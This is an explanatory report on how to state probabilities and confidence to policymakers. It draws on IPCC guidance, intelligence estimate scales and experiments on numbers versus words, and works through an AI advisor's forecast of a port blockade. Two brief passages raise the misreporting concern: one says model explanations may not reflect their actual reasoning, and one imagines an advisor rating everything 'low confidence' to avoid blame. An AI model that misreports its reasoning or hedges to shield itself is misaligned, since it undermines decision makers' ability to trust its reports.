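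In 2018, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues asked IPCC experts what range of probabilities they attached to "likely" and "very unlikely", each paired with high or medium confidence (*Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, 2022). Half of the ranges for "likely" with high confidence fell inside the official 66 to 100 per cent, but only 18 per cent did with medium confidence. For "very unlikely", the shares were 42 and 20 per cent. The test was strict, since a range that only partly overlapped the official one, such as "5 to 15 per cent" for "very unlikely", would have failed. Still, both ends of the experts' ranges were closer to 50 per cent when the label was "medium confidence", so many of them were letting confidence alter the likelihood.

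The same survey found that 81 per cent of the physical scientists always or very frequently followed the guidance, compared with about half of the engineers, life scientists and social scientists. Only 16 physical scientists answered that question, so the size of the gap is uncertain. When evidence and agreement diverged, such as when evidence was robust but agreement was low, 12 to 14 per cent of the experts declined to give any confidence level.

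The scheme can also produce findings that seem to contradict each other. The fifth assessment estimated how far the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. It called warming between 1.5 and 4.5 °C "likely", with high confidence, and warming above 6 °C "very unlikely", with medium confidence. But "likely" means a chance of at least 66 per cent, so the first finding implies that warming above 6 °C has at most about a 33 per cent chance. That conclusion should also have high confidence, which gives the same event two confidence levels.

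One proposed solution is to attach confidence to the stated probability instead of to the event. For example, scientists can have high confidence that the chance of exceeding 6 °C is below 33 per cent but only medium confidence that it is below 10 per cent. For the port, the advisor can similarly have low confidence in the figure of 20 per cent but more confidence that the chance is below 50 per cent, because a vaguer claim needs less evidence.

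Other proposals aim to make the ratings reproducible. In *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026), including Mastrandrea, argue that confidence statements often rest on expert judgement that nobody else could replicate. They would base the ratings on systematic reviews, which look for all the relevant studies under rules set in advance. *Adapting the GRADE approach to guide the evidence assessment in IPCC reports* suggests borrowing from GRADE, a scheme that medical researchers use to rate evidence. One reason GRADE lowers a rating is that the evidence is only indirectly relevant, such as a drug trial on patients unlike the ones a doctor wants to treat. The port advisor's correction has that weakness, because it comes from elections and summits.

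The IPCC appears to be keeping the 2010 guidance for its seventh assessment. An IPCC planning document (2025) lists twelve topics that cut across the working groups, and uncertainty language isn't one of them. More than 600 experts began drafting in Paris in December 2025, according to the IPCC's *Joint First Lead Author Meeting for Working Groups I, II and III* (2025), and no revised guidance seems to have come out since.

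### What counts as evidence and agreement for an AI advisor

An AI advisor can easily produce apparent agreement. Two hundred similar answers from one model should count as one opinion, and similar answers from five models by different developers should count as little more than one, because models tend to share errors.

The five port forecasters also read the same file, which included the base rate of 15 per cent. The advisor therefore can't treat that base rate and their forecasts of 18 to 35 per cent as two methods confirming each other, even though the figures are fairly close. An independent source has to be able to disagree. A retired naval officer who writes down an estimate before seeing the file or the AI forecasts would qualify.

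Mastrandrea and colleagues similarly recommend that human authors each write down an assessment before the discussion starts, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. In a ministry, the analysts should do this before anyone shows them the AI's number. Otherwise, they may agree with it only because they have seen it.

The advisor should be able to trace each claim that affects the estimate to a document or a person, and it should count original sources instead of documents. For example, three news stories and an intelligence summary might all report that the neighbour is refitting its patrol ships, but rely on the same photograph of a dockyard. Together they are one piece of evidence, and someone should check the date of the photograph. A language model that summarises the file may easily present them as four separate pieces.

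If a claim can be traced back only to a language model, it has no support yet. A rule like this might have stopped the false alarm over the Chinese ship's cargo before forces prepared to board. A model's explanation of its forecast isn't evidence either, because models may not report their reasoning accurately. Nor is a model's statement that it is "highly confident", unless someone has checked that its forecasts are better founded when it writes this. People should be able to work out the confidence rating again from the sources.

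### Three parts of confidence

The IPCC's ratings describe the evidence as it stands today. A minister also needs to know whether the estimate is likely to change before the decision. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, include this in their account of confidence, which they wrote mainly with intelligence analysis in mind. They argue that a single label such as "low confidence" runs together three different things:

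- *Reliability of the available evidence* is how far the estimate rests on facts about this case, as opposed to the analyst's starting assumptions.
- *Range of reasonable opinion* is how widely sensible people could differ about the right estimate.
- *Responsiveness to new information* is how much the estimate could change with further study, given the time and resources available.

The search for Osama bin Laden shows why the distinction matters. When President Obama asked how likely it was that bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, the head of the CIA's bin Laden team said 95 per cent and the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, said 60. Obama asked why they differed, and Morell explained that the counterterrorism staff trusted their methods after recent successes, whereas he had worked on the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons and was wary of circumstantial evidence.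 Averaging the two estimates to 78 per cent would have hidden the disagreement that led to this useful conversation.

In autumn 2010 Obama told officials to look for more information. By the following spring they had run out of practical ways to get it, and every week of waiting increased the risk that the people in the compound would leave. The evidence was still circumstantial and opinions still differed. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that responsiveness was the only major part of the uncertainty that had changed, and that this change decided the timing of the raid.

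They also tested whether officials use these distinctions. In 2016 they gave 223 national security professionals at the US National War College three invented decisions, including whether to raid a compound to rescue hostages. In that scenario, analysts put the chance that the hostages were in the compound at either 60 or 75 per cent, depending on the version. The versions also differed in whether the analysts had much reliable evidence, whether they disagreed and whether further study could change their view.

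Each part of confidence affected the officials' answers. When the estimate could still change, their support for delay was about 5.2 to 5.3 on a seven-point scale, whether or not the analysts disagreed. When it was unlikely to change, support was 5.0 if the analysts disagreed and 4.3 if they agreed. It makes sense that the officials wanted to wait if they could learn something by waiting, and that otherwise they were more willing to act when the analysts agreed.

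In a second experiment, 1,000 people without special training made political forecasts and rated the three parts for each one. They gave all three the same rating only 17 per cent of the time, and their ratings differed in consistent ways from question to question. Both officials and untrained people could therefore tell the parts apart, which weakens the excuse that the subject is too abstract for a briefing. The experiments can't show that real leaders make better decisions when they get this information.

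### Rating the port estimate

The advisor can check how reliable its estimate is by changing the base rate it started from. It used 15 per cent, from 40 past crises, but the 12 most similar ones gave 25 per cent, which nearly doubles the odds. With everything else unchanged, the final estimate would rise from 20 to about 32 per cent. The choice of which past crises to count therefore matters almost as much as the strongest news the advisor expects to receive, which is a sign that the evidence is limited.

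Agreement is harder to rate. The base rate and all five forecasts are well below 50 per cent, but they share a source, and the ministry's experts still disagree on important points, such as whether foreign navies would escort merchant ships. A rating of "medium" therefore seems fairer than "high".

As for responsiveness, the advisor has already judged that news could plausibly move the estimate as low as 10 per cent or as high as 35. A simple calculation can check whether this is consistent with an estimate of 20. Suppose the news could only lead to one of those two figures. Then 10 per cent has to be the more probable result, with three chances in five, because

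0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 35% = 20%

If the advisor expected news to push the estimate up on average, it should have raised the estimate already.

Limited evidence and medium agreement justify low confidence. "Very low" would go too far, because the 40 crises really happened and the forecasters have a good record on other political questions. The advisor can give the rating and the reasons in one sentence:

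"We estimate a 20 per cent chance of a blockade within 180 days. We have low confidence in this estimate because we have few comparable crises to go on and nobody has tested our forecasts on naval disputes."

The advisor should add that an ally's answer about escorts could change the figure substantially. The minister can get that answer within weeks, but waiting won't supply a long history of blockades. If the advisor reports only "low confidence", the minister can't tell that asking the ally might fill one gap in the evidence while the other will remain on day 180.

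Under the IPCC's rules, the advisor should not state a likelihood, since its confidence isn't high. But it has good reasons to state one here. The minister has to decide soon and, without a number, will probably guess one, as Schneider warned that users of the emissions scenarios would. IPCC authors also sometimes pair a likelihood with medium confidence, as they did for warming above 6 °C. The advisor does follow the related rule that authors should save low-confidence findings for matters of major concern and explain carefully why they are including them.

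### When leaders merge the two scales or ignore the estimate

A minister who hears "20 per cent, low confidence" may still combine the probability and the confidence level into one impression. If IPCC experts do this with their own scales, a busy politician probably will too. In a 2002 estimate, US intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that this could have meant a 90 per cent chance, or a 60 per cent chance on which most analysts agreed, and that hardly anyone at the time discussed which meaning was intended.

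"Low confidence" leaves it unclear whether the writer has already allowed for the doubts, so a reader may reasonably move the estimate towards 50 per cent or towards the base rate. The advisor can prevent this by explaining that 20 per cent is its best estimate after allowing for those doubts, and that the right figure could be higher or lower.

The more serious danger is that decision makers will dismiss a likely judgement because it is reported with low confidence. In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, briefed President George W. Bush on al-Kibar, a site where Syria was building a nuclear reactor. Hayden had little doubt that the reactor was part of a weapons programme, but he reported that judgement with low confidence because he could find none of the programme's other parts. Bush replied that the low confidence made a pre-emptive strike very difficult to justify, and decided against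 one. Israel destroyed the site later that year.

Friedman and Zeckhauser's account suggests that Bush didn't use the label as an excuse to ignore the warning. Analysts believed the reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon, so the United States had time to learn more. An attack on another country also needs a stronger justification than most decisions. The port minister is considering stockpiling fuel and medicine, which harms nobody, so the minister shouldn't demand as high a standard of proof as Bush did.

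According to standard decision theory, if the minister has to choose now and can learn nothing more, a 20 per cent chance should count the same whether it comes from a thousand cases or from six blockades. Low confidence in the estimate is then a reason to look for more information where possible, and perhaps to favour steps the government can reverse, but not a reason to treat 20 per cent as zero.

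If a report leaves out low-confidence findings, readers may assume there is nothing to worry about. The IPCC's 2007 report left the rapid flow of ice sheets out of its assessment of sea-level rise, though it noted the omission. O'Reilly points out that a levee built for the middle of the projected range is very different from one built for the top.

People with an interest in the outcome can also exploit the labels. O'Reilly describes how Saudi Arabia's delegates repeatedly challenged the wording at the 2021 meeting where governments approved the IPCC's summary. They objected to "dominant", for example, because it wasn't one of the official terms. An official who opposes spending the 30 million could likewise quote only the words "low confidence". A specific reason is harder to misuse, because the official then has to argue about the 40 crises. The advisor may also be tempted to rate everything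 "low confidence" to protect itself from blame. Writing down the criteria for each rating before making the forecast makes this harder.

Dropping confidence from the briefing would be worse, because the minister could not tell this 20 per cent from one based on hundreds of blockades. If there is room for only the confidence label or the reason for it, the advisor should keep the reason. A reason such as "Nobody has tested our forecasts on naval disputes" gives the minister something to ask about and is much harder to mistake for a probability.

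## Choose the words, the numbers and the degree of precision

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies warned that an attack on Yugoslavia "should be considered a serious possibility" that year. A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board that produced the warning, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said he had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The planner was startled because he had understood the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members. One had meant odds of 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the rest were in between.

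The story comes from Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability*, a 1964 essay for CIA colleagues. Kent was most shaken to learn that the board members had worked on the text together without noticing that they disagreed. If the port advisor wrote today that a blockade is "a serious possibility", the navy, the trade ministry and the minister could all accept the sentence while disagreeing about whether to prepare.

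Such misunderstandings can affect major decisions. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) quotes a history of the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. According to that history, a General Gray still regretted in 1977 that he had not insisted on figures, because he thought people had misinterpreted the Joint Chiefs' word "fair".

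Kent's remedy was a chart that gave each phrase a fixed meaning. The first version had eleven phrases, and Kent soon saw that it drew finer distinctions than the evidence could support or readers would notice. The second version started from the numbers and had five steps. "Probable" meant 75 per cent, give or take about 12, and "probably not" meant 30 per cent, give or take about 10. Kent also wanted analysts to reserve "possible", without any adjective, for important events whose odds they could not estimate. The port advisor can follow that rule when it describes a route to a blockade but gives no probability.

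Some colleagues, whom Kent nicknamed the "poets", resisted. One accused him of trying to give language "a bogus precision". Kent conceded that they had one strong argument: many readers are poets too and won't notice a careful choice between "probable" and "almost certain". He gave up on an agreed vocabulary, and vague wording persisted. *It Matters Whether Probabilities are Expressed in Numbers Versus Words* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2016) cites a study of declassified US intelligence estimates from 1964 to 1994, in which 96 per cent of the key judgements had no clear numerical equivalent.

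### Two official scales

American and NATO analysts now have official scales like Kent's. The American scale, often called ICD 203 after the document's number, is part of ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the rules that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets for US agencies. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reproduces the NATO scale. The table lists each scale's terms from least to most likely, so terms in the same row do not match.

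| US term | US range | NATO term | NATO range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Highly unlikely | below 10% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Unlikely | 10–40% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Even chance | 40–60% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Likely | 60–90% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Highly likely | above 90% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | | |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | | |

The port estimate of 20 per cent is well inside NATO's "unlikely", but on the US scale it is on the border between "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The advisor calculated 20.3 per cent before rounding, so an American analyst would call a blockade "unlikely". A small change in one input would have changed that term. If the lowest of the five AI forecasts had been 16 per cent instead of 18, the result would have been 19.8 per cent and the correct US term would have been "very unlikely".

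The scales also conflict elsewhere. An American analyst would call a 42 per cent chance "unlikely", a NATO analyst would call it an "even chance", and the IPCC's "unlikely" covers 0 to 33 per cent. An ally who reads the port report may therefore apply a different scale without knowing it.

Broad bands also hide differences that matter to a decision. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser point out that the American terms don't distinguish a chance of 1 in 5 from one of 1 in 20, although the first is four times as high. A minister might well prepare for an event with a 1 in 5 chance but not for one with a 1 in 20 chance.

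ODNI also bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. The advisor's draft of the port report already keeps the 20 per cent and the "low confidence" in separate sentences.

### What readers think the words mean

A scale helps only if readers know it and use it. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested this with sentences from IPCC reports, such as one calling it "very likely" that heat waves will become more frequent. Participants estimated the probability the authors meant. Some could consult the IPCC's table of definitions, and others saw the numbers in brackets after the term. Those who saw the brackets gave estimates closer to the IPCC's definitions, and according to Mandel and Irwin, a replication with samples from 24 countries in 17 languages found the same.

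*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar test with the US scale. In it, 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian, read eight statements from American intelligence reports. One group saw only the words. A second could click on a link to the official table, a third could see the numbers by hovering over the term, and a fourth saw the numbers in brackets.

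Mandel and Irwin's experiment, with 1,202 people in the United States and Canada, added a group that saw numbers without words. Everyone first saw a version of the NATO scale and then read a forecast about 1,000 civilians in an invented humanitarian crisis. Each group's forecast used a term such as "likely", a range such as 60 to 90 per cent, or both.

All three teams counted how often a participant's best estimate fell inside the official range:

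| Experiment | Words only | Words, with a table of definitions | Words and numbers | Numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budescu and colleagues, IPCC terms | 21% | 19% | 30% | not tested |
| Wintle and colleagues, US terms | 59% | 64% | 82% | not tested |
| Mandel and Irwin, NATO terms | not comparable | 40% | 69% | 69% |

The levels differ between experiments, and Wintle and colleagues suspect this is partly because the IPCC's overlapping ranges confused people. But in each experiment, putting the numbers in the sentence helped a lot, while providing a table hardly helped. One reason is that people often don't look at the table. Fewer than half of Wintle's participants who had a link to it ever clicked on it, and in one of Budescu's studies people opened the table only one time in eight. Busy ministers are unlikely to check it more often than these volunteers did.

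In Mandel and Irwin's test, the typical reading of both "likely" and "unlikely" was about 50 per cent. More than a third of the people who saw only words answered within one percentage point of 50, compared with 9 per cent of those who saw words and numbers and 6 per cent of those who saw only numbers. Many of them may have meant "I don't know". Removing the answers near 50 narrowed the gap between the formats but did not close it.

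These are partly reading tests. Someone who sees "60% to 90%" and answers 75 has copied a number, which doesn't prove any deeper understanding of the forecast. An advisor still wants this result, because the minister ends up with the probability that the advisor meant. But 31 per cent of the people who saw only numbers gave a best estimate outside the range, even though it was still on their screens. Some were probably not paying attention, and others may have given their own opinion of the crisis. Numbers reduce misreading, but the advisor should still check what the minister has understood.

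"Unlikely", the NATO word for the port estimate, did worst of the four terms that Wintle and colleagues tested. People varied more in how they read "unlikely" and "very unlikely" than in how they read the positive terms. A negative word also draws attention to the event not happening, so it can sound like advice. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which people endorsed a medical treatment almost three times as often when told there was "some possibility" it would be effective as when told its effectiveness was "quite uncertain", even though a separate group gave the two phrases the same probabilities. A minister may therefore read "a blockade is unlikely" as advice to save the 30 million, and "there is a real possibility of a blockade" as advice to spend it.

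It is less clear whether an advisor should add a word to a number. In Mandel and Irwin's experiment, words and numbers together did no better than numbers alone. They also cite a study in which people overestimated the risk from a cancer treatment when they read that a side effect affected "up to 1 in 10" patients, and overestimated it much more when the text also called the side effect "common". The best argument for including a word is that the minister's staff will put 20 per cent into words anyway when they pass the forecast on in conversation, and a standard term in brackets gives them a defensible phrase to use.

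### Language models and the word "possible"

An AI system that writes or summarises the report also interprets these words. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 language models to give each of eleven expressions a number from 0 to 100, ten times per expression, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people.

The models ranked the words in the same order as people did and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave higher numbers than people to most of the other words, including "unlikely" and "improbable". The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 on average and people at about 37. The human average is misleading, because people split between readings near zero and near 50.

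This could distort the port report in two ways. An analyst might write that an ally's refusal to send escorts is "possible", meaning only that nobody can rule it out, and a model that summarises the file might treat it as an even chance. Or a model might call a blockade "unlikely", and the minister might assume a lower chance than the model assigns to that word. Petridis and colleagues warn of the same false reassurance when a medical assistant calls side effects "unlikely".

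The test used words in isolation, not in forecasts, and the human studies are decades old, so people's usage may have changed. The newest models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, are no longer the most capable. Petridis and colleagues also found that larger models were generally more consistent. They gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked separately what number that word stood for. The two numbers differed by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 28 for Llama 3 8B. Answering 50 every time would have given an average error of 25.

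In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how sure models are of their own answers. They collected human ratings of 115 expressions and used them to turn the hedges of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 into numbers. In seven of eight tests, the numbers helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. On one set of mathematics problems, GPT-4o's hedges did worse than chance. They got better results by using a model's past answers to learn which number to assign to each of its expressions.

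The port advisor's forecasters can supply numbers directly, so it doesn't need to translate hedges in this way. A simple program can then look up the matching word on the official scale, so a language model doesn't have to choose it. Summaries should not replace the number with the word.

### Whether numbers make leaders rash

Intelligence agencies have long worried that percentages make a guess look like a measurement. A 2007 US estimate said that precise ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". In 2015 the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone percentages for likelihood. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser turned this worry into experimentally testable predictions in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*. If numbers create an illusion of rigour, people who see them should be more eager to act and less willing to wait for more information.

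They presented hypothetical decisions to 407 national security officials, mostly US officers around the rank of colonel, and to members of the public online. In one scenario, the Islamic State is holding three American aid workers hostage in Syria. Half of the participants read that it was "likely" that the hostages were in a particular compound and "very likely" that special forces could then rescue them alive. The others read 65 and 80 per cent in place of those words. Everyone rated their support for the raid, and for waiting, on seven-point scales.

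The clearest result among officials came from a group of 199 who saw only this scenario:

| | Read words | Read numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the raid | 5.33 | 4.52 |
| Support for waiting for more information | 3.14 | 4.11 |

Numbers made these officials more cautious, the opposite of what the agencies feared. The online participants also became less willing to act. But a larger group of 208 officials, who judged a drone strike and military aid as well as the raid, showed no significant difference in overall support (a drop of 0.10 points, p = 0.49). There is therefore strong evidence against the claim that numbers make officials rash, but only moderate evidence that numbers make them careful.

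Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser leave the reason for the caution open. Part of the reason may be that people read the words as higher probabilities than the numbers that replaced them. Wintle's participants put "likely" at about 74 per cent on average, whereas the raid scenario used 65 per cent. Numbers also let a reader do arithmetic. The raid succeeds only if the hostages are there and the soldiers can get them out, so its chance of success is 0.65 × 0.80, or 52 per cent, which is much lower than "likely" and "very likely" suggest.

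In a second experiment, officials and online participants estimated probabilities for 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some chose from seven phrases and others gave percentages. Officials who gave percentages had Brier scores 14 per cent worse than those who used phrases, because their answers were more extreme. Their estimates were on average 26 points away from 50, compared with 19 for the phrase group. The weakest forecasters accounted for most of the gap in scores, and there was no significant difference among the better half. The phrases seem to have limited the effect of overconfidence, since "very likely" covers probabilities that an overconfident person would have put at 95 per cent.

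The experiments only partly support the conclusion that an AI advisor can safely give numbers to a minister. The officials read estimates from human analysts, with a warning that the judgements were subjective and the information incomplete. The experiments did not test whether a number from a machine, without that warning, has the same effect. All of the percentages were also multiples of five. A figure such as "62 per cent", and especially "62.4 per cent", might create an illusion of rigour that "65 per cent" did not.

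The port decision also differs from a hostage rescue, where caution means holding back because a raid risks lives. A cautious minister deciding on the port might save the money until more is known or spend it in case the worst happens.

The second experiment's finding on overconfidence is about people. An AI forecaster's tendency to exaggerate should be measured from its own record, as the port advisor has already done, lowering its estimate as a result. The finding is more of a warning to the ministry's staff. If the AI supplies only a paragraph of hedged prose, an official will have to turn it into a percentage for the minister, a task that the weaker participants did badly.

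### How finely to state a probability

The port calculation gave 20.3 per cent, and the advisor could report that figure, or 20, or "between 10 and 40", or just "unlikely". Each step loses some information, and the Brier score can measure how much. If the true probability is *p* and the report gives *r*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²

The first term on the right comes from the event's own unpredictability, and nobody can avoid it. The second term, the square of the rounding error, is the penalty for rounding. The table gives the largest penalty for various ways of reporting, assuming that a reader who sees only a word takes it to mean the middle of its range.

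| What the reader gets | Largest rounding error | Largest cost to the Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest 1 per cent | 0.5 points | 0.00003 |
| Nearest 5 per cent | 2.5 points | 0.0006 |
| Nearest 10 per cent | 5 points | 0.0025 |
| "Unlikely" on the US scale | 12.5 points | 0.0156 |
| "Unlikely" on the NATO scale | 15 points | 0.0225 |

Rounding to the nearest 5 per cent loses almost no accuracy, but replacing the number with a word can lose far more. If an advisor reports the port's 20 per cent as "unlikely" and the minister takes that to mean 32.5 per cent, the middle of the American range for the word, the expected Brier score worsens by 0.0156. The leading models improved by about that much in a year on ForecastBench, so an agency could lose the whole benefit of a much better forecasting system through its choice of words.

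This calculation assumes the original number is correct, but real forecasts contain errors. If forecasters can't tell 20 per cent from 30, rounding to a broad band might lose nothing. In their study of precision, Friedman and colleagues tested this with 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament. They rounded the forecasts into bands that match common verbal scales, including the one recommended to US analysts, and compared accuracy before and after. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, so the detail lost in rounding had been informative.

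The best forecasters lost the most accuracy when their estimates were grouped into broad categories. Barbara Mellers, a psychologist and one of the researchers, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that worries about false precision can be justified, but that broad categories throw away the beliefs of the most accurate and thoughtful forecasters. Friedman added that precision helped most with very rare events. Both points matter for an AI advisor whose record on public questions is close to that of the best human forecasters.

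Useful detail also has a limit. Wintle and colleagues cite research in which forecasters of events like these could reliably distinguish nine to twelve levels of probability. If the levels were evenly spaced, each would be roughly 8 to 11 points wide. Steps of 5 points are a little finer than that, which leaves a margin for better forecasters. Steps of a tenth of a point are about a hundred times finer. The port estimate can't justify a decimal place, since uncertainty about the correction for past errors alone could put it anywhere from 17 to 25 per cent.

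The advisor can run the same test on its own record. It rounds all its past forecasts to the nearest 5, 10 and 20 points, recalculates the Brier score each time, and picks the coarsest rounding that doesn't noticeably worsen the score. Coarse rounding may even improve a weak forecaster's score by moderating forecasts that were too extreme, as the phrases did for the weaker officials.

Rounding to the nearest 5 points is too crude near 0 and 100 per cent, because it turns a 2 per cent chance into zero and a 3 per cent chance into 5 per cent. These errors barely change the Brier score, but they matter to a government preparing for disasters, because a 2 per cent chance justifies twice the spending of a 1 per cent chance. Below 10 per cent, the advisor should use whole percentages, and below 1 per cent a form such as "about 1 in 500", which is easier to read than 0.2 per cent. Above 90 per cent,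 the same rules apply to the chance that the event won't happen. The advisor should still give no more detail than the evidence supports. If it can't tell 1 in 500 from 1 in 50, it should give both figures and explain why it can't narrow the range.

An advisor who rounds a forecast for the reader should keep the unrounded figure on file and start the next revision from it. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser note that the most effective forecasters revise often and in small amounts, for example from 10 to 12 per cent. If the advisor started each revision from the rounded figure, rounding could erase each small change, and several pieces of news in the same direction might never change the forecast.

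However, rounding the simulation's 62 per cent to "about a 60 per cent chance of a blockade" would make the claim sound more modest but leave it just as unfounded. The exact count, "620 of 1,000 runs", can go in an annex.

### Ranges, frequencies and charts

A single figure is the easiest form to remember, compare and use in a calculation, but it doesn't show how far the estimate could move. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, list ranges and phrases as the main alternatives to a precise value.

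A range shows that the estimate could move, but only if the reader knows what the range describes. The port advisor has calculated five of them:

| Range | What it describes | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| 59 to 65% | Chance variation between simulation runs | Technical annex |
| 18 to 81% | Simulation results under different assumptions | Technical annex, with the assumptions |
| 7 to 29% | Sampling error in the base rate from 40 past crises | Notes on the evidence |
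| 17 to 25% | Uncertainty in the correction for past errors | Notes on the evidence |
| 10 to 35% | How far news before the decision could plausibly move the estimate | Beside the headline figure |

The range of 10 to 35 belongs in the headline because it is relevant to the minister's choice between deciding now and waiting. But readers could easily mistake "plausibly 10 to 35" for a 95 per cent interval, so the report has to explain what would change the figure.

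Giving only the range would be a mistake, because readers would have to choose a point inside it themselves, and officials could quote whichever end suited them, 10 per cent if they opposed the spending or 35 if they favoured it. The range should also show both limits, because Wintle and colleagues report that people read "unlikely" as closer to 50 per cent when it was defined as "< 33%" than when it was defined as "0–33%".

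Frequencies such as "one in five" suit readers who dislike percentages. The intelligence analyst Alan Barnes used a similar form in a Canadian unit between 2004 and 2011, writing, for instance, that a war was "very unlikely (1/10)". Staff had worried that percentages would look like scientific measurements. According to Wintle and colleagues, the staff got used to the numbers, and using them made the staff pay more attention to their judgements and be more open about uncertainty.

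For the port, a reader could take "one in five" to mean that one in five past crises ended in a blockade, when the figure was 6 in 40, or could connect it with the 1,000 simulated crises. The advisor can avoid this confusion by using counts for past or simulated crises and a percentage for its judgement about the future. Very small probabilities are an exception, because "1 in 500" is much easier to grasp than "0.2%".

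Charts are most useful when there is a pattern to see. ODNI tells analysts to use visual material where it conveys something better than text, and holds it to the same standards as the writing. A single probability has no pattern, so a pie chart with a fifth shaded adds only decoration. A line chart of the port estimate week by week would be more helpful, especially with a note on the news behind each change. If the advisor wants to show the range, it can draw a bar from 0 to 100 per cent, with a mark at 20 and light shading from 10 to 35.

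Advisors should not put a histogram of the 1,000 simulation runs beside the estimate. The tall column for "blockade" would dominate the page, and few readers would remember a caption explaining that it describes language models. Even a well-founded chart can fail to get its point across, as Bernanke argued about the Bank of England's fan charts. The sentence that states the estimate therefore has to be clear without a chart.

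### A rule for the port report

These findings lead to a simple procedure:

1. Take the number directly from the forecast. Don't ask a person or a model to derive it from a phrase.
2. Round it to the nearest 5 per cent between 10 and 90 per cent, and more finely outside those limits if the evidence allows. Write "about" to show that it is rounded.
3. If the reader's organisation has a verbal scale, put its term in brackets after the number. Otherwise leave the word out.
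4. Give a range with two limits, and explain what could move the estimate within it.
5. State confidence in a separate sentence, with the reason.

Friedman and colleagues recommend adding numbers to the words that analysts already use, which would be much better than using words alone. It makes sense to go slightly further and put the number first, because the number is the advisor's actual judgement and the word only labels it.

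The minister's government uses the NATO scale, so the advisor writes:

"We put the chance of a blockade within 180 days at about 20 per cent (unlikely), with a plausible range of 10 to 35 per cent. An ally's promise of naval escorts could lower it towards 10, and a call-up of the neighbour's reserve crews could raise it towards 35."

Every figure from 10 to 35 per cent is "unlikely" on the NATO scale. If the neighbour calls up its crews, the chance of a blockade could rise by three quarters and the word in brackets would still be "unlikely". A minister who remembered only the word would miss the change.

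## How decision makers respond to AI advice

Suppose the port minister thought the chance of a blockade was 50 per cent, based on newspaper stories and a tense call with the neighbour's ambassador, before reading the forecast of about 20 per cent. The minister might then stay at 50, move to 20 or settle somewhere in between.

Researchers have tested how much AI advice influences people, including soldiers and security officials. Some experiments found that people followed bad AI advice, some found that people avoided AI advice, and one found that the advice made no detectable difference. Much of the disagreement arises because the experiments measured different things.

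### How researchers measure reliance

In a typical experiment, a participant makes a judgment alone, sees the AI's advice and then makes a final judgment. The researchers compare both judgments with the truth. They need the first judgment because a participant who ends up agreeing with the AI may have already agreed with it before seeing the advice.

If there are only two possible answers, such as "friendly" or "hostile", each trial has one of four outcomes:

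| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participant follows it | Correct use | Over-reliance (automation bias) |
| Participant rejects it | Under-reliance (algorithm aversion) | Correct rejection |

For numerical answers, researchers calculate the *weight of advice*, the share of the distance towards the advice that a person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

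A minister who changes an estimate from 50 to 35 per cent after reading a forecast of 20 per cent has given the forecast a weight of (35 − 50)/(20 − 50), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. The ratio becomes erratic when the advice is close to the initial estimate. A minister who went from 21 to 23 per cent after reading the same forecast would get a weight of −2, although the estimate had hardly changed.

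This formula doesn't include the true value, so a high weight isn't necessarily over-reliance. The right weight depends on how accurate the advice is compared with the reader's own judgment. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) uses a standard model in which the reader weights each source by its precision, which is higher when its errors are smaller. If the advice is *r* times as precise as the reader's own estimate, and their errors are independent, the advice should get a weight of *r*/(1 + *r*). Equally precise sources get 0.5 each, and advice three times as precise gets 0.75.

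The table of four outcomes doesn't suit the port forecast, because a 20 per cent forecast of a blockade is neither right nor wrong, whether or not the blockade starts. For a probability, appropriate reliance means giving the advisor about as much weight as its record justifies, and judging whether a minister does so takes many forecasts.

### Aircraft identification by the public and by cadets

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's. They practised five times with feedback, then identified ten partly or fully obscured aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, a supposed teammate then suggested an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and the participant could switch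 answers. The teammate was described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still being in training.

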